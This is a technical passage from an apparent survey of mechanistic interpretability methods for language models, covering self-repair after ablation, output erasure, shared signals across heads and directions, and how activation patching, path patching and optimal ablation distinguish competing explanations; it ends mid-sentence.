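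### Several mechanisms or one standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. They identified two mechanisms, and the simpler one needs no later head or MLP at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every remaining contribution. Let $L$ be the original logit, $d$ the head's direct effect, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ the scales before and after the ablation. If the replacement has no direct effect of its own,

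$$\text{total effect} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,d - \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)L$$

Suppose $L = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and the scale shrinks so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The total effect is then $0.51 - 0.30 = 0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit. At a ratio of 1.04, ablating the head would raise the logit.

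Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again using the tokens where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair.

Their other mechanism is a small set of neurons in later MLPs that counteract a head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. Both the set of neurons and the amount of repair vary from prompt to prompt. For the same head, the repair can be almost nothing on one token and more than the original direct effect on another. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token did not clearly indicate how much damage ablation would do. The 70% figure from Chinchilla is therefore an average that may not hold for a particular head or prompt.

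In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a single explanation. They propose that the components that seem to react to an ablation already oppose the signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. A single ablation can't test this because it gives only two data points, which could fit a component that switches on suddenly as well as one that changes steadily. They therefore varied the signal in steps.

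They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the average of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then gives a "dose" of the original signal:

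$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is 1 in the intact model. It is 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the statements, and −1 when the neuron takes its value from the partner.

Ordinary ablations also give a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a hypothetical neuron has the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on a true statement, which pushes it far past the value for a false one. On a false statement the dose is +4, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. A zero ablation can therefore produce an exaggerated total effect without any loss of information. Early outputs that stay far from zero on all prompts would be especially prone to this problem.

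Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later neuron or other direction $r$ supported the right verdict at each dose. To do this, they replaced its activation with the one it takes on the partner statement, with the core adjusted to match, and recorded the fall in the margin between the right and wrong answers. Their law is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

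The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes without the core's signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the contribution depends on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. One Gemma neuron, for instance, went from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the core's signal. In the toy model, an eraser gives a line, while a backup that switches on only when needed gives a jump.

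Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. The weights alone partly predicted the size of a slope, which correlated with how closely the core's output direction matched what the later direction responds to (rank correlations of 0.55–0.82).

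| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | samples of training text | true and false statements |
| What they changed | one attention head at a time | one or two MLP neurons |
| Explanation of repair | normalisation, varying sets of neurons, probably more | a fixed response proportional to the signal |
| Role of normalisation | possibly 30% of repair | at most 4.5% of the response they checked |
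| Variation between prompts | large | lines fitted to averages |

The two figures for normalisation conflict less than they seem to. Rescaling matters in Rushing and Nanda's formula because it enlarges the whole logit, including the contributions of components that haven't changed. Ahmad and colleagues measure one direction at a time by taking the difference between two runs with the same dose, so most of that enlargement cancels.

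The law also applies to averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so its good fit doesn't rule out sudden changes on individual prompts. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, its average could still change smoothly. Nor does the fit explain the variation that Rushing and Nanda found.

Ahmad and colleagues state other limits themselves. They studied only one token position and, apart from the test on GPT-2 small, only one task. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the law holds only from −1 to 1, and many zero ablations fall outside that range. They also chose the 81 directions for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays is little evidence about networks in general.

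The backup name movers fit part of this account. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that their contribution rises gradually as more name movers are removed, as a linear relationship would predict. But these backups contributed +0.57 to the correct name in the intact model, so as a group they weren't opposing it. They are counterweights only in that they contribute less when the name movers' signal is present. The copy-suppression heads are a better example of counterweights, since they lower the answer's logit even before any heads are removed and respond directly to the signal. Pythia's backups don't respond to it directly, so comparing weights along the direct path probably wouldn't predict them.

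### Erasure of an early head's output in gelu-4l

Erasure also affects how to interpret direct logit attribution, which treats a head's output as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) found a head whose output doesn't stay there. It is L0H2, head number 2 in the first layer of gelu-4l, a four-layer model with a residual stream 512 numbers wide.

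To follow its output $b$ through the network, they calculated how much of it a later state of the stream $a$ still contains:

$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that L0H2's output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left in that direction. The median ratio across 300 texts stayed close to 1 through the first two layers, then fell to 0.12 after attention in the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they typically removed about 91% of its output.

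Those heads might have written such vectors even without L0H2's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the values of the third-layer heads and left it in place everywhere else. The ratio after that layer rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads receiving L0H2's output through their values, an example of value composition.

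Janiak and colleagues then compared direct logit attributions for the model's two most likely next tokens. The more L0H2 seemed to raise one token's logit relative to the other's, the more the erasing heads did the opposite (a correlation of −0.70). On average, the part of their output that depended on L0H2 cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution to the difference between the two logits.

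Direct logit attribution correctly gives L0H2's direct effect, which is defined with the erasing heads held at their original outputs. But it is a mistake to treat that effect as the head's contribution to the prediction. If an experimenter ablated L0H2, the erasing heads would have nothing to cancel, and the logits would change much less than the direct effect suggests.

Here the direct effect is too large compared with the total effect, which is the reverse of the mismatch in early layers. But components in the first two layers can use L0H2's output before the third layer removes it, so an early output could have a large indirect effect and still leave almost no trace in the final stream. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, and they didn't measure what the intermediate layers use its output for. Csordás and colleagues found that contributions in much of the first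 half of Llama 3.1 70B also tend to cancel what is already in the stream, but this doesn't show that specific later heads erase the outputs of specific earlier ones.

Misleading attributions can look convincing. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", gelu-4l predicts "bottom", and L0H2 has a high direct logit attribution for "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, the attribution hardly changed, so the head's output points towards "bottom" whatever the text is about. They found three more such prompts, including one where the head seemed to help complete "Michigan" with "State". Four other heads with high attributions on these prompts passed the same test, because their attributions changed greatly when their input did.

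Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching and averaging over prompts with different correct answers. Averaging helps because a nearly fixed output can't favour the correct answer on every prompt. L0H2 gets credit when "bottom" is correct, but would get an equal penalty when "top" is correct.

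## Signals shared by several heads, layers or directions

Backup heads hide the loss of a component by changing what they add. A component can also look dispensable when nothing after it reacts, simply because another component already carries the same signal. In the smallest example, the output is the larger of two copies:

$$Y = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = 1$$

Removing either copy leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Anyone who tests the copies one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the whole output depends on the pair.

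A transformer can compute the OR of two signals with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a one-layer model in which two heads each add 1 to the residual stream and the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts the heads add. The output is 1 if at least one head adds its 1, and 0 if neither does. None of the paper's three automatic search methods found both heads.

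Other ways of combining two signals give different results:

| Output | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Gain from restoring one when both are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger of the two (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| smaller of the two (AND) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sum (ADDER) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The labels come from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). Heimersheim and Nanda point out that noising reveals both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR, and denoising does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses both methods to tell the three cases apart.

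Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version. If $E(A)$ is the loss from removing $A$ alone, then

$$E(A \text{ and } B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A, B)$$

The interaction $I$ is 1 for the maximum of two copies, −1 for the minimum and 0 for the sum. With more components, each subset of two or more has its own interaction term. One attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which gives 4,083 interaction terms in addition to the 12 single effects.

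Replacing the outputs of more heads can even do less damage. On the name task, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered GPT-2 small's score by 4.75 logits, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, and replacing their outputs then lowers the score by 1.44. Once the circuit heads' outputs have been replaced, the other heads push the model's output towards the wrong name, so replacing theirs as well raises the score by 1.08.

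### Sharing between heads and layers in Laya

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied sharing between heads and between layers in Laya, a 28-layer model with 421 million parameters that chooses between answer options instead of generating text. Each option has a short name and a description, and the model scores the option at a marker token in front of it. The researchers moved each name onto another option's description, so names and descriptions favoured different answers. On 320 such questions, a fine-tuned Laya followed the name 66.9% of the time.

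They then either stopped the markers from attending to their own option's name or replaced the outputs of heads with averages.

| Intervention | Where | Drop in answers that follow the name |
|---|---|---|
| block attention from markers to names | layers 14–17 | 50.7 points |
| block attention from markers to names | layer 16, the strongest single layer | 41.2 points |
| average the outputs of all 16 heads | layer 12, the strongest single layer | 12.2 points |
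| average the output of one head | the strongest head | 8.8 points |

No single layer matched the four-layer window, but layer 16 came fairly close, so the layers share the signal only in part. The heads share it much more. On question types that played no part in ranking the heads, averaging the top 20 together lowered name-following only from 75.0% to 65.0%. Averaging the top 40 lowered it to 40.6%, but it also cut accuracy on the ordinary questions from 90.3% to 74.7%, so these heads do other work too. (In Llama 2-7B, the three heads that help to join split words also had a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest.)

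Layer 16 shows that ablating a whole layer can be misleading. Blocking one kind of attention in that layer had a very large effect, but averaging all its heads lowered name-following by less than five points. In these layers the markers also collect the descriptions, which favour the other answer. Averaging the whole layer removes both signals, and the effects of removing them probably cancel out.

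The experiment shows how sharing signals distorts ablation results, but it isn't evidence that early layers of language models share signals in this way. Laya differs from ordinary language models, the questions were synthetic, and the relevant layers are in the middle of the network, whereas Khan and colleagues had predicted the first third.

Joint ablations also need a control, because removing hundreds of heads may ruin a model whichever heads they are. Wang, who grouped heads by the connections in their weights, found that averaging the outputs of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B removed 97.1% of the benefit of induction. Doing the same to an equally large group of the remaining heads removed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, however, ablating random groups matched by layer also removed 97.1%, so the damage in that model is weak evidence about the chosen heads. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) found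 that single-head rankings did not fully predict the damage from joint ablations in video transformers either.

### Sharing between directions

Within one layer, the same information can lie along several directions of the residual stream. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the stream. They then remove the direction the probe uses. If $w$ is that direction, with length 1, the stream $h$ becomes

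$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

When researchers try to remove information from a model, the information is usually still there afterwards, according to *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026). The paper argues that the model's accuracy after the attempt therefore doesn't show whether it needs the information, even if accuracy falls a lot or not at all.

Suppose the stream holds a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can recover $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. Although $y$ is still available, the model fails if its later layers use the first coordinate and is unaffected if they use the second.

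Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In the first layer of the bracket transformer, a probe had an accuracy of 1.000 before the direction was removed, and a newly trained probe had 1.000 afterward. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Removing the direction still reduced the bracket networks' task accuracy by close to a third. This shows that they depended on the direction, but not that they depended on the information, because the ablation left the information in place.

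A better test removes the probe's direction, then keeps training new probes and removing their directions until no probe beats chance or 100 directions are gone. Jiang compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The table gives the average share of above-chance accuracy that the transformers lost.

| Task and layer | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
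|---|---|---|---|
| brackets, first layer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| brackets, first layer | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| odd or even, last layer | 32 | 52% | 0% |
| odd or even, last layer | 96 on average | 95% | 0% |

On the odd-or-even task, removing a single direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, but removing the whole set left the transformer barely able to do the task. The transformer therefore relied on the information, even though the single removals had made it look irrelevant. For the first-layer result, the comparison at 32 removed directions is more useful than the one at 100, because the stream is only 128 numbers wide and removing 100 directions is destructive whatever they encode. Even after 100 removals, a new probe was right 31% of the time, against about 9% by chance.

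The test also misses information that a linear probe can't detect. In one Mamba network, a different type of model, removing 23 directions reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but the network still solved the task. The sets of directions are also larger in larger models. In a fine-tuned Pythia-160M, removing 256 of 768 directions eliminated 71% of its above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task, compared with 2% for random directions. However, the result varied widely between training runs, and the probes often still beat chance.

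### Removing first-layer components together

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses what happens when several components carry the distinction between two kinds of input. Take two inputs, A and B, and a score whose sign decides the answer. A needs a positive score and B a negative one. Let $u_i(x)$ be what component $i$ adds to the score on input $x$, and let $c$ be a constant:

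$$s(x) = c + \sum_i u_i(x)$$

After some components are removed, the scores of A and B differ only by what the remaining components contribute to the difference. If nothing remains, both inputs get the same score and therefore the same answer, so one of them must be wrong. Khemais calls this conditional collapse. (His theorem covers the case where both scores end up at the average of the original two, which also requires the removed contributions on A and B to cancel.)

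For example, let three components each add 1 on A and −0.5 on B, with $c = 0.5$.

| Components removed | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | −1 |
| one | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| two | 1.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing any one component changes neither answer. Removing all three makes the model treat B as if it were A.

Khemais looked for this in five tiny transformers, each with four layers and a vocabulary of ten tokens. Each input contained three key-value pairs, and the network had to output the value of one key. A marker indicated whether the query showed the key itself or a coded version that the network had to decode first. In every network, two components in the first layer helped carry this distinction. He edited their weights to remove the few directions involved, first for the stronger component and then for both.

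In one network, the stronger component was a head. Without its contribution, the network wrongly decoded plain queries, giving the corresponding wrong answer 93% of the time, but still answered 96.3% of coded queries correctly. Also editing the first layer's MLP reversed the failure instead of adding to it. The network then treated 97.7% of coded queries as plain and answered 99.7% of plain ones correctly. In both cases, the network treated the two kinds of query alike, as the theory predicts.

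Simple addition can't produce such a reversal if both removals meet the theorem's conditions. Khemais found that the removed contributions were far from cancelling, so the joint removal did not meet those conditions. The MLP also receives the head's output, so removing the head changes what the MLP adds. Across 39 combinations of removed components, the additive model tended to predict the edited network less accurately when such interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations did not separate them in the full set.

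The other four networks gave less clear results. Their highest rates of needless decoding ranged from 41% to 87%, and their highest rates of literal reading from 1% to 47%. The experiments show that first-layer components can share a signal and that removing several together can have a different effect from removing one, but they don't show that removing several always does more damage.

### Why patching and ablation disagree

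Patching a component into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, while ablating it in an intact run tests whether it is necessary. In Khemais's additive model, the change in B's score is

$$\text{patching } i \text{ from A into B:}\quad u_i(A) - u_i(B)$$

$$\text{ablating } i \text{ in B:}\quad -u_i(B)$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between A and B, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its contribution to B. In the three-component example, patching one component from A into B raises B's score from −1 to 0.5 and changes the answer. Removing all three components from B raises the score by the same amount, but removing one raises it only to −0.5. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation, even though no later component compensates for the removal.

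Khemais found the same disagreement in a trained network's first-layer MLP. Patching only this MLP's output moved the score a median of 104% of the way to its value on the other input and changed the answer in 85% of cases. But removing the relevant directions from the MLP's weights still left 57% of answers correct.

In GPT-2 small, the two methods disagree in opposite directions for late and early heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that copying name mover 9.9's output into a corrupted prompt (denoising) restored 2.58 logits, more than any other head, while replacing it in the intact prompt removed only 0.29. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads restored almost nothing, yet all of them ranked among the 26 most important heads when the researchers replaced outputs in the intact prompt. Denoising alone would miss most of these early heads because restoring one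 in a prompt with no repeated name leaves the rest of the chain corrupted, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

Even two ways of disturbing an intact run can disagree. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's layers at the last token of factual prompts, either with zeros or with outputs from another prompt. They measured the average squared change in the gap between the logits of the right and a wrong answer. For the first MLP, the swap had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing. The MLP ranked first among the 24 attention layers and MLPs by the swap, but ninth by zeroing and eleventh by direct logit attribution. (Earlier studies that found removing this MLP ruinous removed it at every token.)

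In one example, Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output for the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. The effect shrank by more than half when both prompts expressed the same relation, so the inserted output apparently steered later layers toward the wrong kind of answer. Holding the late layers at their original outputs removed 82% of the swap's effect. The first MLP therefore affects the answer mostly through later components, chiefly late MLPs.

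This could mean that some of the damage in Chinchilla 7B came from misleading rather than missing information, since McGrath and colleagues also inserted outputs from other prompts at the last token. But the pattern depends on the task. On the name task, zeroing GPT-2 small's first MLP did more damage than swapping its output.

In a small informal experiment from 2026, copying and zeroing the same attention output gave different results, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of redundancy. The experiment used one pair of prompts with the 24-layer Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. Each prompt listed four fruits and then repeated three, and the model had to name the missing one, "Mango" in the first prompt and "Orange" in the second. The logit of "Mango" minus that of "Orange" was 9.35 in the first run and −10.72 in the second. Copying the output of layer 12's attention from the first run into the second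 closed 79.9% of this gap, but zeroing that output in the first run left 92.6% of the original 9.35.

Layer 12 mainly supported "Orange" on the second prompt, so ablating it on the first removed little. Zeroing its output on the second prompt moved the logit difference from −10.72 to 0.08. By Khemais's formulas, the layer contributed about 0.7 on the first prompt and −10.8 on the second, so patching should close about 57% of the gap even if no other component duplicates the layer's work. Other components do carry some of the distinction, since the two prompts still differed by 8.6 logits without the layer. A single pair of prompts can't show whether this holds more generally.

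### Comparing a whole layer with its heads

Ablating a whole layer removes all its components jointly. Comparing the damage with the direct effects of single heads therefore mixes the difference between direct and total effects with the difference between removing one component and removing many. Suppose two heads in an early layer supply the two copies from the first example, and a later MLP takes the larger. Each head has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 0, but removing the layer has a total effect of 1, which the single-head results can't account for.

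Direct effects avoid this problem because they add up exactly when the normalisation scale is fixed, so a layer's direct effect is the sum of those of its heads and its MLP. It is therefore fair to compare a layer's direct effect with the damage from removing that layer, or a head's direct effect with the damage from removing that head. McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures for whole attention layers and whole MLPs in Chinchilla and still found the gap, so sharing between heads can't explain it in that model. Sharing can explain why removing an early layer may do far more damage than removing any one of its heads. If the copies of a signal are in different layers, even removing a whole layer may do no harm.

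## How patching tells the explanations apart

Most of the explanations predict a small direct effect and a large total effect, so measuring that gap again can't show which is right. But they predict different results when an experimenter changes the replacement activation, the token positions patched, or the path by which the change reaches later components. Researchers have mostly tested these changes separately and in different models, but one can combine them into a single procedure for studying an early layer whose removal does unexplained damage.

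### A procedure for one early layer

Let $z$ be the layer's output, with attention and MLP taken together, and let $z'$ be its replacement. Choose the prompts and the measure in advance, for example the logit of the right token minus that of a wrong one. Then:

1. Measure the direct and total effects with the same $z'$ at the same tokens.
2. Repeat this with zeros, with the layer's mean output at each position, with its outputs on other prompts and, if possible, with the constant vector that does the least damage.
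3. Replace the output at one group of tokens at a time: the first token, the tokens of the relevant word or name, the other earlier tokens, and the last token.
4. Let the replacement reach only one kind of input in later layers: the queries, the keys, the values or the MLP inputs.

Step 1 avoids comparing a direct logit attribution, which assumes a replacement of zero, with the damage from a resample ablation.

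For step 4, let $x_l$ be the stream that enters a later layer $l$ when the early layer keeps its original output. To test the keys, we compute every later key from $x_l + (z' - z)$ and every other input from $x_l$. We recompute all later components, so $x_l$ also changes once the altered keys change a head's output. Every path from the early layer first enters a later query, key, value or MLP input, or goes directly to the unembedding. Replacing $z$ with $z'$ in all five must therefore reproduce the total effect, which is a useful check on the code.

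In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) ran a coarser version of step 4 on five Pythia models. They subtracted a component's output from the inputs of either all later attention layers or all later MLPs, and measured the rise in perplexity.

Once one kind of input stands out, path patching into single heads or MLPs can identify the mediators. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this order, from large pieces to small ones. They also point out that path patching distinguishes a later component that carries the early signal to the output from one that only boosts or cancels a signal that also gets there directly. Ordinary patching can't tell these two cases apart.

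### What each explanation predicts

The last column gives a result that would rule out the explanation as the main cause of the damage.

| Explanation | Direct and total effects | Replacements | Tokens | Route | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steering later attention | small direct, large total | mean and resample ablation both do damage | tokens that later heads match with each other | queries and keys | little damage when $z'$ reaches all later queries and keys together |
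| word representations | small direct, large total | mean and resample ablation both do damage | the word's own tokens, especially its last piece | keys, values and MLP inputs | little damage when $z'$ replaces the output only at the word's tokens |
| factual recall | zero direct at the subject, large total | damage if the other prompt has a different subject | usually the last subject token | MLP inputs at the subject | equal damage when later MLPs at the subject keep their original outputs |
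| massive activation | zero direct after the first token, large total | zeros do great damage, the mean at each position does little | first token | keys, perhaps values | great damage from the mean at each position |
| weaker compensation for early layers | total below direct, but only for later layers | any | any | any | freezing backup components adds as much damage for an early layer as for a late one |
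| shared signals | small total for single components, large for the whole layer | mean and resample ablation both do damage | wherever the copies are | several, each nearly harmless alone | single losses that add up to the joint loss |
| measurement error | the gap shrinks when both effects use the same $z'$ | damage varies widely, and the least harmful constant does little | no fixed pattern | no fixed pattern | great damage even with the least harmful constant |

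More than one row can apply to the same layer. For example, zeroing a model's first MLP might remove a massive activation at the first token and word representations at all the others. Steps 2 and 3 would then measure how much each loss contributes to the damage. The factual-recall row uses the severing test that Meng and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL. Compensation can't explain the damage by itself, so that row applies only in combination with another.

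### Why the effects of separate routes need not add up

Step 4 gives one number per route, but these numbers don't necessarily add up to the total effect, because routes can interact. Suppose a later head's attention score is a query times a key, and the early layer raises both from 1 to 2. The score then rises from 1 to 4, a total effect of 3. Raising only the query or only the key adds 1 to the score, so the two separate effects sum to 2.

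| Query | Key | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Removing the layer lowers the score by 3, from 4 to 1. Cutting only the query route lowers it by 2, and so does cutting only the key route, so the two losses add up to 4. If we start with the layer removed and restore only one route, the score rises from 1 to 2 whichever route we choose, so the two gains add up to 2. All of these measurements are correct, even though neither sum equals 3.

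To see why they disagree, let $q$ and $k$ be the query and key without the layer, and let $a$ and $b$ be what the layer adds to them. Then

$$(q+a)(k+b) - qk = ak + qb + ab$$

Here each of the three terms is 1. The last one, $ab$, is present only when both routes are open. Cutting either route removes it, so the sum of the two losses counts it twice. The sum of the two gains omits it, because restoring only one route doesn't bring it back. The $ab$ term corresponds to the part of the attention score where an early head contributes to both the query and the key.

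A clear report would give the loss from each cut, the loss from both, and the interaction $I$ from the previous section, which is $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$ here. It would also include the measurement's starting point, because the same calculation with gains gives $3 - 1 - 1 = +1$. Percentages of the total would mislead, since each route would get 67%. Averaging each route's loss and gain gives 1.5 per route, which adds up to 3. These averages don't show the interaction, so the report should give both.

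Five routes can be open or cut in 32 combinations. A smaller plan needs only 11 altered runs: five that each cut one route, five that each restore one route while the others stay cut, and one that removes the layer entirely. If the damage from cutting a route differs greatly from the recovery when it is restored, the route's effect depends on whether the other routes are open.

The interaction also depends on what the experimenter measures. Suppose the head can attend to only one other token, whose score is 2. Attention to the first token is then 0.88 with the layer intact, 0.50 with either route cut and 0.27 with both cut. Cutting either route alone loses 0.38 and cutting both loses 0.61, so the interaction is −0.15, or about a quarter of the joint loss instead of a third.

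In the induction experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the shares left unexplained by the value, query and key hypotheses separately add up to 134%, while the three hypotheses together left 72% unexplained. These figures average absolute changes, so the separate shares would not have to add up to the joint one even if the routes didn't interact. In a signed average, improvements on some prompts can cancel damage on others, so it is safer to report both averages. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also take the replacements for all altered routes from a single other prompt. In step 4, this would keep the altered queries and keys from carrying information about two different texts.

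They also warn that a poor explanation can seem to account for most of the effect when the total effect is huge, as it often is for early layers. Suppose removing a layer of GPT-2 raises the loss from 3 to 23, and restoring one route brings it down to 11. This recovers 60% of the damage, but the loss is still higher than the 10.8 that a model would get by giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability. It would help to measure recovery from that level, or from the loss of a model that predicts each token only from how common it is.

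### Replacements that mislead later layers

An ablation can do damage both because later layers lose the information in the original output and because they receive something else in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or the replacement may conflict with the rest of the residual stream and produce a state that never occurred in training.

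Their method, optimal ablation, reduces spoofing by replacing the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x, a), M(x))\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The optimal constant is the value of $a$ that minimizes the expected loss $g(a)$. If the replacement is instead drawn at random, independently of the prompt, the expected loss is an average of $g$ over the possible values, which can't be lower than the minimum of $g$. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose the replacement independently of the prompt, so none of them can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. Any extra damage they do must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information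 about the prompt than their replacements do.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name task. Counterfactual ablation replaces the output of a head or MLP with its output on a copy of the prompt that has random, distinct names.

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
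|---|---|---|
| zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and over four fifths of the damage from resample ablation. Measurement error is therefore a serious candidate explanation when the only evidence is a single ablation. But these are medians over the whole network, so they don't show how much of the damage from removing an early layer would remain without spoofing.

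No formula gives $a^*$, so researchers find it by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent until the loss on validation prompts stops improving, for at most 1,000 steps. In an early layer, the first token should have its own constant for the same reason it needs its own mean.

Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may spoof to some extent. If the first MLP represents words, there may be no vector that later layers would treat as "no particular word". Severe damage under optimal ablation shows that no constant can replace the layer's output, which is strong evidence that the output's variation matters. But part of the damage may still come from spoofing.

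### The choice of the other prompt

Resample ablation and patching test only what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list ways to change the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and each change tests something different.

| Names in the other prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John, Alice, John | where the model represents the name |
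| John, Mary, Mary | the identity and position of the right answer |
| Mary, John, Mary | the identity of the right answer, since its position stays the same |
| John, Mary, Alice | whatever depends on a name being repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | all the components involved |

None of these alters the word "store", so the first layer's output there stays almost the same, and swapping it has almost no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. A small effect from such a swap is therefore compatible with great damage from an ablation that changes the layer's output at every word. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using similar prompts to find out what a component tracks, and a wide range of prompts to confirm an explanation. The experimenter confirms it by corrupting everything that should be irrelevant under the explanation and checking that the behaviour stays the same.

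The choice of the other prompt can also help separate missing facts from confusion. To study "The Space Needle is in downtown", one could take the early output from the name of another Seattle landmark, which changes the subject but not the correct answer. If the prediction of "Seattle" weakens as much as it does after a swap with a landmark in Paris, a mismatch has probably confused the model, because the inserted name should lead to the same city.

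Corrupting the input with random noise gives less control than replacing it with another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing the key tokens with similar ones instead of adding noise. It reports tentative evidence that some corruptions make a model behave abnormally, but its experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to six billion parameters.

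### Effects through the normalisation scale

A component can change the prediction without favouring any token, by increasing the norm of the residual stream. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 5 and 0, and a component adds a vector that the unembedding ignores but that raises the scale $\sigma$ by 25%. The logits become 4 and 0, so the first token goes from being 148 times as likely as the second to 55 times as likely. Direct logit attribution still gives the component a score of zero.

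In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that work this way in the last MLP of GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and several other models. They call them entropy neurons because the neurons mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions, out of the residual stream's 768, that the unembedding maps to almost zero.

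To isolate the effect of the scale, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its mean value twice, once letting the final normalisation recompute and once keeping its scale at the original value. If $E_{\text{free}}$ and $E_{\text{frozen}}$ are the average absolute changes in loss, the share that depends on the scale is

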